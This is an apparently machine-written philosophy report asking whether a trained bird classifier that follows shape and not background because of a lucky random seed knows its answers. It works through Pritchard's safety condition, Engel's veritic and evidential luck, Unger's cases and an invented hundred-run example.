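# Is a lucky training seed compatible with knowledge? Capacity luck, veritic luck and constitutive luck in trained classifiers

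## What a training seed decides, and the kinds of luck that bear on knowledge

A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices made in training a machine-learning model. Two training runs with the same data, architecture and settings but different seeds can produce models that rely on different features of the input. Both models may classify every test photo correctly, even if one relies on a feature that bears on the answer and the other on a feature that merely accompanied the answer in the data. Someone who ends up with the first model has had some luck.

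Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, do not treat all luck alike. Most accept that a person can know what she sees even if she is lucky to have working eyes or a working brain, but most deny that she knows something if her belief about it is true only by luck. A lucky seed resembles both cases. It also resembles a kind of luck that Thomas Nagel described in moral philosophy, luck in what one is like. The philosophers who drew these distinctions had people in mind, so a verdict on seeds is an application of their principles and should not be attributed to them.

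### Seeds, features and shortcuts

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photo, and returns one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets these weights. It starts with random values, runs a small batch of labelled photos through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of these steps, each with another batch, the error on the training photos is close to zero.

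Chance enters training through the starting weights and the order of the photos. The computer gets both from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence and so, apart from small hardware irregularities, the same network. A rerun is a training run with the same data, architecture and settings but a different seed. People tend to pick seeds without much thought; 0 and 42 are popular.

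A feature is a property of the input that the network's output depends on. It is sound if it bears on the label itself, as a bird's shape does when the label is the kind of bird. It is a shortcut if it matches the label in the training data but may not match it elsewhere, like the background of the photo. Suppose every water bird in the training photos sits on water and every land bird sits in front of trees. A network can then label every photo correctly by using either shape or background, so the training error doesn't distinguish between them. Small differences between runs can affect which feature the network ends up using, such as whether the starting weights respond slightly more strongly to ripples or to bills, and which photos come early. Once the network gets the labels right using one feature, little error remains to push the weights towards the other.

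Testing may not reveal the difference between the two networks. Developers usually hold back some of the photos from training to use as a validation set. But these come from the same collection, so if water birds always sit on water in the training photos, they probably do in the validation set too. Only photos in which shape and background indicate different labels could tell the two networks apart.

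### A hundred runs on the same birds

Take an invented example, with invented numbers. A classifier sorts photos of water birds and land birds. Its developers could train it with any of 100 seeds, and the results would be these:

| The network follows | Runs out of 100 | Score in validation | Score in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bird's shape | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| the background | 70 | 100% | 95% |

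Shape always fits the label. The background fits it in every validation photo and in 95% of the photos that the classifier meets in deployment, that is, in actual use. (Real networks often follow a mixture of features, and how much real seeds differ is a matter for experiment.)

Out of 1,000 deployment photos, about 950 show a bird where one would expect it, and all 100 networks label them correctly. The remaining 50 show a duck on a lawn or a crow on a beach, and on those 30 networks are right and 70 are wrong. A perfect validation score doesn't show which kind of network one has, because both kinds always get one. The probability that a given run follows shape is 30% both before and after the test. The difference may not show up quickly in deployment either, since a background network has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the twentieth power) of labelling its first twenty photos correctly.

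Suppose the developers train once, with a seed they picked for no reason, and get a network that follows shape. It receives a photo of a duck on a lawn and returns "water bird", which is true. If they had picked another seed, the answer would probably have been "land bird".

We assume, for the sake of argument, that a classifier's output on a photo is the classifier's belief. Readers who don't accept this can ask the same question about a user who reads the output and believes it.

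### Good reasons, a true belief and no knowledge

For a long time, philosophers usually defined knowledge as justified true belief. Truth alone is not enough, because guesses can be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a card player who is fond of the jack of hearts and says that it is on top of a freshly shuffled deck of 32 cards. He turns out to be right, but he didn't know it was there. The justification requirement was meant to exclude such luck, since a person with good evidence seemed to be right because of that evidence.

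In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples, and philosophers have been producing more ever since. A familiar one fits the bird example fairly well, because it also involves recognising an animal by its looks. In Pritchard's (2015) version, from *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, a farmer looks across a field in good light and at close range, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and believes that there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a hairy dog, but there is a sheep hidden behind it. His belief is true and he has an excellent reason for it, but that reason has nothing to do with the sheep, and hardly anyone wants to say that he knows.

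Such cases are possible because a person can be fully justified in believing something and still be wrong. She can therefore also be fully justified and turn out to be right because of something unconnected with her justification.

### Luck that does no harm

Some luck is present in everything anyone knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a twin who has exactly the same experiences and memories as an ordinary person but lives in a world where a demon makes nearly all his beliefs false. The ordinary person is lucky that her senses are reliable in the world she lives in, and if that luck ruled out knowledge, nobody would know anything about the world around them.

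Peter Unger seems to have been the first epistemologist to draw the consequence. Unger (1968), in *An Analysis of Factual Knowledge*, proposes that a man knows something exactly when it is "not at all accidental" that he is right about it. This rules out accident in the relation between the man and the fact, but allows it in the fact itself, the man's existence or his abilities. In one of Unger's examples, a servant amuses himself by convincing a landowner that there is a rosebush on the estate. The servant thinks this is false, but there is a rosebush in a far corner, so the owner is right by accident. One day the owner rides into that corner and sees the bush, and from then on he knows. The bush and the owner are the same as before, but he is now right because he has seen the bush.

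Later writers gave names to the three harmless kinds of luck in Unger's account:

- *Propositional luck* is luck in the fact. Two vehicles collide by accident, and a bystander who watches knows that they collided.
- *Existential luck* is luck in being there at all. In Unger's story three villains are about to push a rock on to a man who is watching a turtle, when three bricks fall independently from an old wall and kill all three of them. The man is alive by an absurd coincidence. He still knows that the turtle is crawling along the ground.
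- *Facultative luck* is luck in having the abilities that knowledge takes. Unger mentions abilities without giving this kind a story like the turtle watcher's, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies one: a bullet enters someone's head and narrowly misses every region of the brain needed for thought. She is extremely lucky to be able to know things, and she can know a great many, including that someone shot her.

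Capacity luck is a plainer name for facultative luck. A lucky seed most obviously resembles this kind of luck, since the seed can determine whether the network is able to recognise a water bird away from water. The resemblance is imperfect because the woman with the bullet wound had her abilities beforehand and kept them, whereas the network had none before training.

Unger also allows that a person can know something he learned by accident. An employee who happens to be standing near an office and overhears that he is about to lose his job knows that he is, even though he was there by accident. In 1992 Mylan Engel defined this sort of luck and distinguished it from the kind that prevents knowledge. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, *evidential luck* is present when it is just a matter of luck that a person has the evidence she has, but, given that evidence, it is not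 a matter of luck that her belief is true. *Veritic luck* is present when, given her evidence, it is just a matter of luck that her belief is true. A bank teller has evidential luck when a robber's mask slips for a moment and she sees that he is the president of the bank. She is lucky to have seen his face, but she knows who he is. The farmer has veritic luck because, given the sight of a hairy dog, it is pure coincidence that the field contains a sheep.

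Both harmless sorts of luck can occur together. Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, imagines a woman who escapes a sniper's bullet because she happens to glance down and sees that her socks don't match. She is lucky to be alive and lucky to have looked. But she got a good look at her socks, and given that, it isn't luck that she is right about them.

Engel held that veritic luck alone destroys knowledge. Hamid Vahid disagreed in 2001, holding that a person also lacks knowledge if she is justified but could easily have been unjustified in holding the same belief. That principle would count against knowledge based on a lucky seed, since the developers could easily have ended up with a worse network. But it seems too strong. The bank teller is a counterexample from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She could easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer and so had no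 justification for believing that the robber was the president, yet she plainly knows that he was.

### Luck as a matter of nearby possibilities

Duncan Pritchard starts by defining luck, which Engel's definitions leave unexplained. He uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A world is close to the actual one if little would have to change to get there. On the account in Pritchard (2015), an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of close worlds with the same relevant starting conditions. The closer the worlds in which it doesn't happen, the greater the luck.

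How close a possible outcome is differs from how probable it is. Pritchard compares losing a national lottery with losing a bet, at the same odds, that he will win the Olympic 100 metres. The lottery loser had bad luck, because a few balls needed only to fall a little differently for the ticket to win. Losing the other bet would not usually be called bad luck, because a great deal would have to be different for Pritchard to win the race.

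Applied to belief, this gives a modal definition of veritic luck, in terms of what could have happened. In Pritchard's 2003 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, a belief is true by veritic luck if and only if it is true in the actual world but false in "nearly all" nearby worlds in which the person forms it in the same manner. By 2015 Pritchard had lowered the threshold to false belief on the same basis in "a wide class" of close worlds. In the example of the duck on the lawn, if the reruns are the close worlds, 70 in 100 of them end in error, which is surely "a wide class" but probably not "nearly all".

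Both versions hold fixed how the person forms the belief, and Pritchard uses this to explain why evidential luck is harmless. The teller might easily not have seen the face, but in the close worlds where she does see it and goes by what she sees, her belief is true.

Suppose the photo is held fixed, so that it shows the same duck in every nearby world. Then "this is a water bird" is true in all of them, and no network that gives that answer could be wrong. The 70 bad reruns are wrong because they answer "land bird", so a test of only the belief actually held would miss all their errors. Pritchard (2013) addresses the same problem in arithmetic. Someone who flips a coin to settle sums may come to believe that 2+2=4, which could not have been false, but they obviously do not know it. Pritchard's solution is to count every false belief that the same way of forming beliefs would have produced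 in nearby worlds, including false beliefs in other propositions. The coin could easily have led to the belief that 2+2=5. With this amendment, the reruns' wrong answers are at least eligible to count.

### Strong and weak safety

The safety condition excludes veritic luck in this sense. A belief is safe if, formed the way it was, it could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* distinguishes two strengths. A true belief is *strongly safe* if it is true in all the closest worlds in which the person holds it, and *weakly safe* if it is true in the overwhelming majority of the nearby worlds in which she holds it. According to the same article, Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any close world. Pritchard's later formulation allows no error in the very closest worlds and a little in those somewhat further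 away.

The lottery shows why the strength of the safety condition matters. Suppose a ticket holder believes she has lost, and her only reason is the long odds. Her belief is weakly safe because it is true in the overwhelming majority of nearby worlds, but many philosophers say that she doesn't know she has lost until she hears the result. She can learn it from a reliable newspaper even though, as Pritchard observes, a misprint is more likely than a win. His explanation is that she would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, while a misprint would require a series of failures by people whose job is to catch errors.

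Unger had noticed the same thing with smaller numbers. In *An Analysis of Factual Knowledge*, a man correctly concludes that the top card of a shuffled deck is white because 99 of the 100 cards are white. Unger finds it unclear whether the man knows this. With 85 white cards he clearly does not. But a man who adds and checks sums on paper, and gets 99 in 100 right, does know the answers he gets right. Unger says he can't explain the difference. The background network's 95% accuracy falls between the proportions of white cards in the two decks. If other deployment photos count as close cases, an error rate of one in twenty rules out knowledge under strong safety and may or may not be tolerable under weak safety. So even with the unlucky seed, it isn't clear-cut whether the network knows when the bird happens to be where one would expect it.

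Strong safety has problems of its own. Peter Murphy illustrates one with a case that Saul Kripke had devised against a rival condition. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a county is full of barn façades, all of them red, with a few real barns, some red and some blue. Mary looks at a blue barn. Her belief that it is a blue barn is strongly safe, because there are no blue façades for her to mistake for one, but her belief that it is a barn is not strongly safe. If knowledge were simply strongly safe true belief, she would know that she is looking at a blue barn without knowing that she is looking at a barn.

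A safe belief can still be true by luck in Engel's sense. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta describe a Smith who has strong but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and who infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Smith knows nothing about Brown, who happens to have no musical talent, so the inferred belief is true in every nearby world and is therefore safe. Given Smith's evidence, though, its truth is a coincidence. If that is right, safety may be necessary for knowledge but is not enough to exclude luck, and the case involves veritic luck on Engel's definition but not on Pritchard's.

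For seeds, the more pressing problem is what "nearby" means. In *Epistemic Luck*, a review of Pritchard's 2005 book of the same name, Leite (2006) complains that Pritchard never says clearly what "nearby possible worlds" means, so it is hard to tell whether a particular belief meets the condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on safety offers some guidance. It makes closeness depend on the believer, the belief, the time and the method, and it allows a world with a different past to count as close. Reruns of training differ from the actual world in their past, so the fact that the actual network's training is over does not by itself rule them out.

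Whether the other possible seeds matter to knowledge depends largely on what we take the belief-forming method to be. If the method is to apply this trained network to a photo, the seed was fixed before the method was used, and in every nearby world where the method is used, the network follows shape. If the method is to train a network on these photos and believe its output, 70 of the 100 seeds produce a network that classifies the duck on the lawn as a land bird.

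## The view that a lucky seed is only luck in having a capacity

If the method is only to apply the trained network, the shape network is like the woman whose brain the bullet missed. She is very lucky to be able to know things, but she does know them. On what one might call the capacity view, the shape network was likewise lucky to acquire the ability to recognise water birds, and when it recognises the duck on the lawn, it knows that the duck is a water bird.

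### From the seed to the answer

The weights are fixed after training, and the network computes its answer from the photo of the duck and the weights alone, so the seed can affect the answer only through the weights. In the 30 good runs, the weights give the network a faculty for telling birds apart by shape, and in the invented example shape always fits the label. A network with that faculty is bound to answer "water bird" correctly when given the photo, so it needs no luck beyond the luck of getting the faculty.

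Pritchard separates luck in being able to know from luck in being right by asking how the person formed her belief. The woman who looked down as the sniper fired saw her odd socks at close range. Another woman happens to pass a colleague's door just as the colleague, who always tells the truth, is saying on the phone that somebody's socks don't match. She would have heard nothing a moment earlier or later, but she hears every word. Given how they formed their beliefs, neither woman is lucky to be right. Pritchard contrasts them with a woman who sees a cardboard cut-out of a sniper in an office window and believes that there is a sniper in the building. A real sniper is hiding behind the cut-out, but she is right only by luck, because she would have believed the same thing if the sniper had been late. The shape network responded to the duck itself, so it belongs with the two women who know.

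In *No Luck With Knowledge?*, Baumann takes the luck that matters to be the luck a true belief still has once we take as given the person's abilities, circumstances and evidence. Luck in abilities or circumstances, he says, is "unproblematically compatible with knowledge". His agreement with the orthodox view on this point carries some weight because he departs from it elsewhere, arguing that even some of the remaining luck is harmless.

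His example of luck in abilities is a mathematician who is lucky to be talented enough to prove that Fermat was right. This example is closer to the lucky seed than the bullet example is, because the mathematician was lucky to get his talent and not merely to keep it. *An Analysis of Factual Knowledge* describes a case with no history of learning at all. Scientists duplicate a person who knows a lot of physics, and Unger holds that the duplicate knows the physics too, although he bases it on false memories of experiments he never did. But the scientists chose their original on purpose, so it is no accident that the duplicate is right, whereas nobody chose the seed for what it would produce. Whether a faculty acquired by accident is as good as one acquired by design needs its own discussion.

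Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, calls luck of roughly this sort *genealogical luck*, the luck of having a history that helps or hinders knowledge. She is defending philosophers' judgments against critics who distrust them because of their origins, for example in evolution or a particular culture. She replies that anyone who already accepts that forces outside our control can settle whether we know something need not worry much about genealogical luck, though she allows that people who dislike that premise might suspend judgment instead. She also distinguishes attaining knowledge from deserving praise for it, which seems right for seeds as well. Developers who typed 42 as the seed and got a shape network deserve no credit for the choice, but it doesn't follow that the network's answers fall short of knowledge.

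### Why it isn't enough that the seed came first

A case by Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh suggests that the capacity view can't rest on timing alone, because the luck in drawing the seed may still matter after the draw is over. Someone pours a glass of water and drinks it next to a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have spitefully put a tasteless, odourless, colourless toxin in the water. Neta and Rohrbaugh think the drinker knows the water is pure. Pritchard thinks the drinker doesn't know this, even though the lottery is over and the water is fine, because the drinker could so easily have drunk the toxin without noticing.

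If Pritchard is right, a draw that is already over can keep a later belief from being knowledge, so a defender of the capacity view must explain why the seed is different. The best explanation is that the seed changes the network's ability to tell the birds apart and leaves the birds as they were, while the lottery changes only what is in the glass. The drinker's sense of taste stays the same and can't detect the toxin. Pritchard similarly explains the difference between the drinker and the woman at her colleague's door. She was lucky to get the opportunity, but her good hearing left her well placed to exploit it, while the drinker is surrounded by things that look and taste like water but might not be. Like the woman, the shape network is well placed to exploit its opportunity when it is shown a photo of a duck.

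Pritchard also requires that a knower's success reflect her abilities. He imagines a woman who predicts the colour of the next person's socks by flipping a coin, while a helpful demon secretly changes the socks to match. She can't go wrong, but she doesn't know the colour, because her beliefs don't depend on what colour the socks are. The shape network doesn't have this problem, because its answer changes if one replaces the duck with a crow.

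A more general argument for the capacity view starts from the demon's victim, whose case shows that everyone is lucky to have reliable senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same luck even in theories that tie knowledge to reliable processes or to safety: a person is lucky to have safe beliefs, even though it isn't luck that those beliefs are true. This doesn't settle the matter for seeds, because the demon's world is remote, while a different number could easily have given a bad seed. One could accept remote bad luck as compatible with knowledge without accepting bad luck that nearly happened. The bullet is a better precedent for seeds because it nearly hit.

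### The seed as a source of evidence

One could instead classify the seed's luck as evidential. Both kinds of network receive the same photo, but one relies on the bird and the other on the lawn. If a network's evidence is whatever it relies on, the seed determines what evidence the network has.

The shape network then fits Engel's definition of evidential luck. It is lucky to have its evidence, since 70 of the 100 seeds would have led it to rely on the lawn instead. Given that evidence, it isn't lucky to be right, since no land bird has the shape of a duck. It is like the bank teller, who knows who the robber is.

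Someone might reply that the evidence is the whole photo, which every network receives. If so, the seed affects only what the network can do with the evidence. That is an ability, so the luck is again capacity luck. Engel defines veritic luck as luck in whether a particular belief is true, given the evidence for it. The luck here isn't veritic in that sense, even though networks with the same evidence give different answers. If the photo shows a duck, the belief that it shows a water bird is true whichever network holds it, and the seed affects only whether a network comes to hold it.

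That last step has a problem, because a network that tossed a coin while "looking" at the duck could also come to hold the true belief, and that belief would not be knowledge. So the evidence should be what the belief actually rests on, which favours the first way of counting. The shape network knows on either way of counting. Whether we call its luck "capacity" or "evidential" depends on whether we count picking out the right cue as part of having the evidence or as part of the skill of using it.

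### What the background network lacks

On the capacity view, the unlucky seed does not directly undermine knowledge either. If the background network does not know that a duck on a pond is a water bird, this is because it relies on the pond to classify the image.

A condition called *sensitivity* brings this out. In the version Pritchard discusses, a true belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, provided she formed her belief in the same way. If a crow replaced the duck and the pond stayed the same, the background network would still answer "water bird", so its belief about the duck is insensitive. The shape network's belief about the duck is sensitive.

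But insensitive beliefs can apparently be knowledge. Pritchard's example is a woman who has seen her colleague's odd socks all day and believes that the colleague is still wearing them on the train home. If an armed thief had stolen the socks, she would still believe this. Most people would say that she knows, because such a theft is far-fetched. Pritchard adds in a note that if the colleague often took her socks off on the train, we would no longer be tempted to say that the woman knows.

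Whether the background network knows also depends on its circumstances. In the invented deployment, birds turn up in unexpected places much more often than thieves steal socks on trains. This is a fairly good reason to deny that the network knows about the duck on the pond, although the earlier comparison with Unger's cards suggested that a 5% error rate leaves some room for argument. The same network, with the same weights, might know in a place where crows never go near water and ducks never leave it.

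Suppose that all 100 seeds had produced background networks and everything else had stayed the same. No run would have been unlucky compared with the others, but the background network would have been just as poorly placed to recognise a duck. If only one seed in 100 had produced a shape network, the capacity view implies that this network would know as much about ducks as one that every seed would have produced. Some people will find this hard to accept, particularly if they imagine one seed in a million. A defender of the view can reply that a person who survives a million-to-one brain injury doesn't know less than a person who survives a milder one.

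### Vahid's objection

The best support for Vahid's principle, that someone who could easily have been unjustified doesn't know, is a case from Gilbert Harman. Jill reads in a reputable newspaper that the President has been assassinated, which is true. Television stations then broadcast a fabricated retraction, and people who see it no longer know what to believe. Jill usually turns on the television when she gets home, but today she doesn't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists are still divided over whether she knows. Vahid holds that she doesn't, because she could easily have lost her justification. Engel holds that she does, because what she read was accurate and, given that, it isn't luck that she is right.

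One might try to save the principle from the bank teller case by applying it only to the exact belief the person holds. It would then not apply to the teller, because if she had never seen the face, she would not have believed that the robber was the bank president. It probably would not apply to Jill either, because after the retraction she would not have known what to believe. But this reading has a strange result for seeds, because it counts against knowledge on an easy photo and not on a difficult one. On the easy photo, of a duck on a pond, the background networks share the shape network's belief and hold it on a worse basis, so the shape network would not know. On the difficult photo, of a duck on a lawn, the background networks hold a different belief, so the principle gives no reason to deny that the shape network knows.

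On the looser reading, which Vahid needs for the Jill case, the principle counts against the shape network in both photos, but also against the teller. So neither reading helps an opponent of the capacity view.

The reply leaves one difference between the cases unaddressed. If the teller had not looked up, she would have had no opinion about who the robber was, whereas the network would have misclassified the duck on the lawn if the developers had picked one of the 70 other seeds. An opponent may object to this nearby error without accepting Vahid's principle, but the objection is then that the belief could easily have been false, which is an objection from safety.

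### What the networks can't tell about themselves

Both kinds of network output only a label for a bird, and neither can identify the cue it follows. Lasonen-Aarnio (2007), in *Review of Duncan Pritchard's Epistemic Luck*, describes Pritchard's example of a person in a similar position, the naive chicken-sexer, who can reliably tell male chicks from female ones but has no idea how she does it or even that she is reliable. Her beliefs are safe, but as far as she can tell by reflection, it is only luck that they are true. Pritchard calls this *reflective luck*.

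His definition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, makes a true belief reflectively lucky if it would be false in nearly all the nearby worlds consistent with what the person can know by reflection alone. This doesn't fit seeds well. Suppose the network can't rule out that any of the 100 seeds produced it. All 100 networks are right about the duck on the pond, and 70 are wrong about the duck on the lawn, which is fewer than "nearly all". The article raises a similar doubt about the definition, because for every world where a demon deceives us there is another where a kind demon makes our beliefs true. The idea behind the definition still applies, though, because the shape network has no evidence that it is the better one.

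Pritchard accepts that ordinary knowledge can survive reflective luck, but he thinks such luck excludes a more demanding kind of knowledge. Lasonen-Aarnio reports that, in his view, people who lack this second kind can't properly claim what they know or take responsibility for it. Internalists hold that all knowledge requires reasons accessible to reflection, so they should deny that the chicken-sexer knows, and presumably that either network does. This would defeat the capacity view's verdict, but the seed would be irrelevant, because a shape network that every seed would have produced would have no more access to such reasons.

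Reflective luck matters more for knowing that one knows. On most accounts a person knows something if she meets the conditions for knowledge, whether or not she knows that she meets them. A classifier that has beliefs only about birds doesn't have the further belief that it knows, so the question is whether its developers can know that it does. Richard Feldman has argued that it is fairly easy to be justified in thinking that one is not the victim of a Gettier case, because one has rarely turned out to be. Engel replies that most victims never find out. His reply applies to the developers, since neither a perfect validation score nor a short run of correct answers in deployment would show them which kind of network they have. So even if their network knows that the duck is a water bird, they don't know that it knows, though testing it on a few photos of ducks on lawns would help them a great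 deal.

A person who learns about the other seeds may also lose ordinary knowledge. Suppose a user sees the network's answers but not the photos. She learns that 70 of the 100 seeds lead to background networks, but she doesn't know which kind she has. For a random deployment photo, she should think the answer is about 96.5% likely to be right (0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 95%). If someone tells her that the bird in this photo is out of its usual place, the probability falls to 30%, and she is no longer justified in believing the answer, even though it is true.

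The same facts might deprive her of knowledge even if she never heard them. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Klein defined a *defeater* as a true proposition that would remove a person's justification if added to her evidence, and some philosophers hold that a defeater rules out knowledge even if the person is unaware of it. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson thought this definition too broad. In their example, a teacher sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a library book. Unknown to the teacher, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away and that his twin John was in the library. Hearing this would remove the teacher's justification. But the mother is delusional, the twin doesn't exist, and it seems wrong that her remark should deprive the teacher of his knowledge. The 70 bad seeds may be misleading in much the same way, since the network the user relies on isn't one of them. Unlike the mother's story,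 though, the statistic about the seeds is accurate, and a cautious user would be right to act on it.

### How narrow the method may be

This report has so far treated "apply this trained network" as the method. Lasonen-Aarnio gives a reason to doubt such choices. She argues that whether luck counts as evidential or veritic depends on how one describes the way the subject formed the belief, and that there may be no general rule for choosing the description. In one case, John is meticulously reliable about the time but enjoys sending tourists to stations that don't exist. A tourist who needs both the time and a station happens to ask him only for the time. She seems to learn it, which suggests that her method is relying on John *for the time*. But equally narrow descriptions would imply that a mother can know, by wishful thinking, that her extremely cautious son has never had an accident.

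Another of her cases is more awkward for the capacity view. Henry is walking through a country where strange air currents cause hallucinations of barns, and he goes from hallucinating barns to seeing them without noticing any change. He now sees a real barn and believes it is there. Pritchard is inclined to treat perception and hallucination as different methods, which would make Henry's luck evidential and therefore harmless. Yet it is hard to believe that Henry knows. On the capacity view, classifying by shape and classifying by background are likewise different methods, so the lucky network counts as knowing.

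The two cases differ because Henry keeps switching and could make a mistake at the next field, whereas the shape network will apply the same weights that recognised the duck to the next photo. A user would be much more like Henry if each photo went to a network newly trained with a new seed. This difference gives the defender a reason to draw the boundary at the finished weights without assuming that the network knows. But the reason concerns how people use the network, and someone who thinks that training is part of how the belief came about can still ask what would have happened with another seed.

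## The view that a lucky seed makes the model's beliefs true by luck

Someone who counts training as part of how the belief came about can reach the opposite verdict. On this view, which we might call the veritic view, the developers' method is to train a network on these photos and believe whatever it outputs. Rerunning the training uses the same method again, and 70 reruns in 100 give the wrong answer about a water bird on a lawn. So even when the actual network gets such a photo right, its answer could easily have been wrong, and the network therefore doesn't know that the bird is a water bird.

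### Why a rerun looks like a nearby case

Pritchard's account of luck holds the relevant initial conditions fixed. He explains why a lottery win is lucky by keeping the purchase of the ticket, the fairness of the lottery, the odds and the way of selecting the winner the same, and varying only the draw. In training, the corresponding conditions are the photos, the architecture and the settings, and the seed corresponds to the draw. If we held the seed fixed too, nothing about the resulting network would be lucky, but by the same reasoning nobody would be lucky to win a lottery.

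Worlds with another seed also seem very close. Somebody only has to type 43 instead of 42 before training starts. Pritchard makes the degree of luck depend on this kind of closeness, so someone whom a bullet misses by a few inches is luckier than someone whom it misses by a yard. By that standard, the developers were very lucky that their model got the duck on the lawn right.

The fact that the seed has already been drawn does not obviously help either. Pritchard denies that the person in Neta and Rohrbaugh's example knows her water is pure, even though the lottery that could have led someone to poison it took place before she drank.

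### A gull over the sea and a gull on a lawn

The strength of this argument depends on the photo. In a photo of a gull flying over the sea, the bird's shape and the background both indicate a water bird, but they conflict in a photo of a gull standing on a lawn. With either photo, we can change the bird's surroundings without changing the network, or retrain the network with a new seed and show it the same photo.

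If the gull moves from the sea to the lawn, the shape network still classifies it correctly, but the background network misclassifies it. If the seed changes instead, all 100 runs classify the sea photo correctly, but 70 of them misclassify the lawn photo.

| The actual answer | If the gull changes places | If the seed changes |
|---|---|---|
| shape network, gull over the sea | still right | right in 100 runs of 100 |
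| shape network, gull on a lawn | still right | wrong in 70 runs of 100 |
| background network, gull over the sea | wrong | right in 100 runs of 100 |

(The background network gets the gull on the lawn wrong to begin with, so there is no question of its knowing.)

The shape network would still have classified the gull on the lawn correctly against a different background, but a different seed could have produced a network that got it wrong. Every rerun of the background network's training would have classified the gull over the sea correctly, although the network would get the gull wrong if the background changed. A supporter of the veritic view who varies only the seed therefore has no grounds for saying that the background network is right about the gull over the sea by luck.

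One can also vary both the seed and the photo. A redrawn network errs on 3.5% of deployment photos on average (0.7 × 5%), which is low enough that it might be compatible with weak safety. But all of these errors occur on the 5% of photos that show a bird out of place, where the error rate is 70%.

Pritchard gives more weight to closer worlds, and a world with the same gull, the same lawn and another seed is presumably closer than one in which the bird is different too. This suggests that the relevant figure is 70% for the gull on the lawn and, by the same reasoning, 0% for the gull over the sea. So even if one accepts that reruns are nearby cases, whether a lucky seed makes a network's beliefs true by luck depends on the photo and on what one allows to vary.

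### A wrong answer is a different belief

The 70 bad reruns answer "land bird", so they count against the shape network's answer only if safety also covers false beliefs in other propositions, as Pritchard's does. He applies this wider form to the coin-tosser's sums and to a case of diagnosis, which is closer to what a classifier does.

The case comes from Ian Church. Dr Jones concludes from Smith's symptoms and a blood test that Smith has virus X. An unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and Smith has antibodies to virus X only because his body keeps their levels high long after an infection. But he has just caught virus X again, too recently for it to show. If he was virtually certain to catch it before seeing the doctor, he has virus X in every close world, so nobody in those worlds can falsely believe that he does. Pritchard replies that if Smith's antibodies had been lower and his symptoms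 less clear, Dr Jones would probably have wrongly concluded that he didn't have virus X, or that he had some other virus. The bad reruns produce a mistake of this kind, since "land bird" is a wrong answer to the question that the shape network answers correctly.

*Beware of Safety* (2019) distinguishes a belief's being safely true from a believer's being safe from error. It argues that only the second matters to us, because we want right answers to our questions, whatever those answers are. Someone about to train a network with an arbitrary seed is not safe from error about gulls on lawns, even if the belief she ends up with could not have been false. But the paper uses this distinction to argue that epistemology should drop the usual notion of safety altogether. A supporter of the veritic view would have to keep a safety condition and apply it to the believer rather than the belief.

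The wider form also needs a limit. If every false belief on the same basis counts, the reruns' mistakes about gulls on lawns may count against the shape network's answer about a gull over the sea, which no rerun gets wrong. The natural limit seems to be to count only answers to the same question about the same photo, but then the background network's answer about the gull over the sea is safe.

### How many bad seeds it takes

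Seventy bad seeds in 100 are not "nearly all", so the right answer about the lawn photo isn't true by veritic luck on Pritchard's 2003 definition. On other definitions it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to Pritchard a version that requires error in only a majority of nearby worlds. It reports that Mark Heller (1999) thought one world with a false belief was enough, provided the context made that world relevant. If 40 seeds in 100 were bad, the answer would be lucky on Heller's definition, provided the reruns were relevant, but not on either of Pritchard's.

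This matters less than it seems to, because knowledge requires safety, and the shape network's answer is far from safe. Only 30 runs in 100 get the lawn photo right, which is too few even for weak safety. The answer is therefore neither lucky by the "nearly all" definition nor safe. Paulson (2023) says in *Luck and Reasons* that Pritchard's 2005 book counts a true belief as veritically lucky if and only if it is unsafe. If so, the network's answer is veritically lucky after all, and the "nearly all" definition was too demanding.

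The veritic view faces a harder problem when bad seeds are rare. Suppose the developers collect better photos, and only one seed in a million gives a background network. Training would still have used that seed if a single number had been different, just as a losing lottery ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. If Pritchard's treatment of lotteries carries over, one bad seed in a million would keep the shape network from knowing that the gull on the lawn is a water bird, which is hard to believe. The same treatment would also imply that hardly any network trained from a random start could know the answer to a difficult question, since there is nearly always some seed that would have led to a mistake.

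Borges (2016), in *Bad Luck for the Anti-Luck Epistemologist*, rejects the premise and objects to Pritchard's separating possibility from probability. He thinks that probability is a guide to possibility, so something very improbable isn't close. This would make the network's beliefs safe. But it would also make the ticket holder's belief that she has lost safe, and Pritchard would lose his explanation of why she doesn't know. With 70 bad seeds in 100, a supporter of the veritic view doesn't need to take sides in this dispute.

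### Luck inside the process

Jonathan Vandenburgh's *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) applies safety directly to trained classifiers. It starts with a case from DeGrave and colleagues (2021), in which a hospital trains a model to detect Covid from chest X-rays. The images with Covid come from one collection and those without it from another. The model does very well in testing, partly because it has learned to tell the two collections apart, for instance by the amount of empty space above the patient's shoulders.

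Vandenburgh argues that a model like this may be reliable enough to justify belief in its outputs without enabling anyone to know they are true. He compares it with Russell's stopped clock, which someone happens to look at when it shows the right time. Reading clocks is a good way to tell the time, so the problem in Russell's example is in the environment. But when a model relies on the wrong feature, Vandenburgh says, the way the belief is formed depends on luck.

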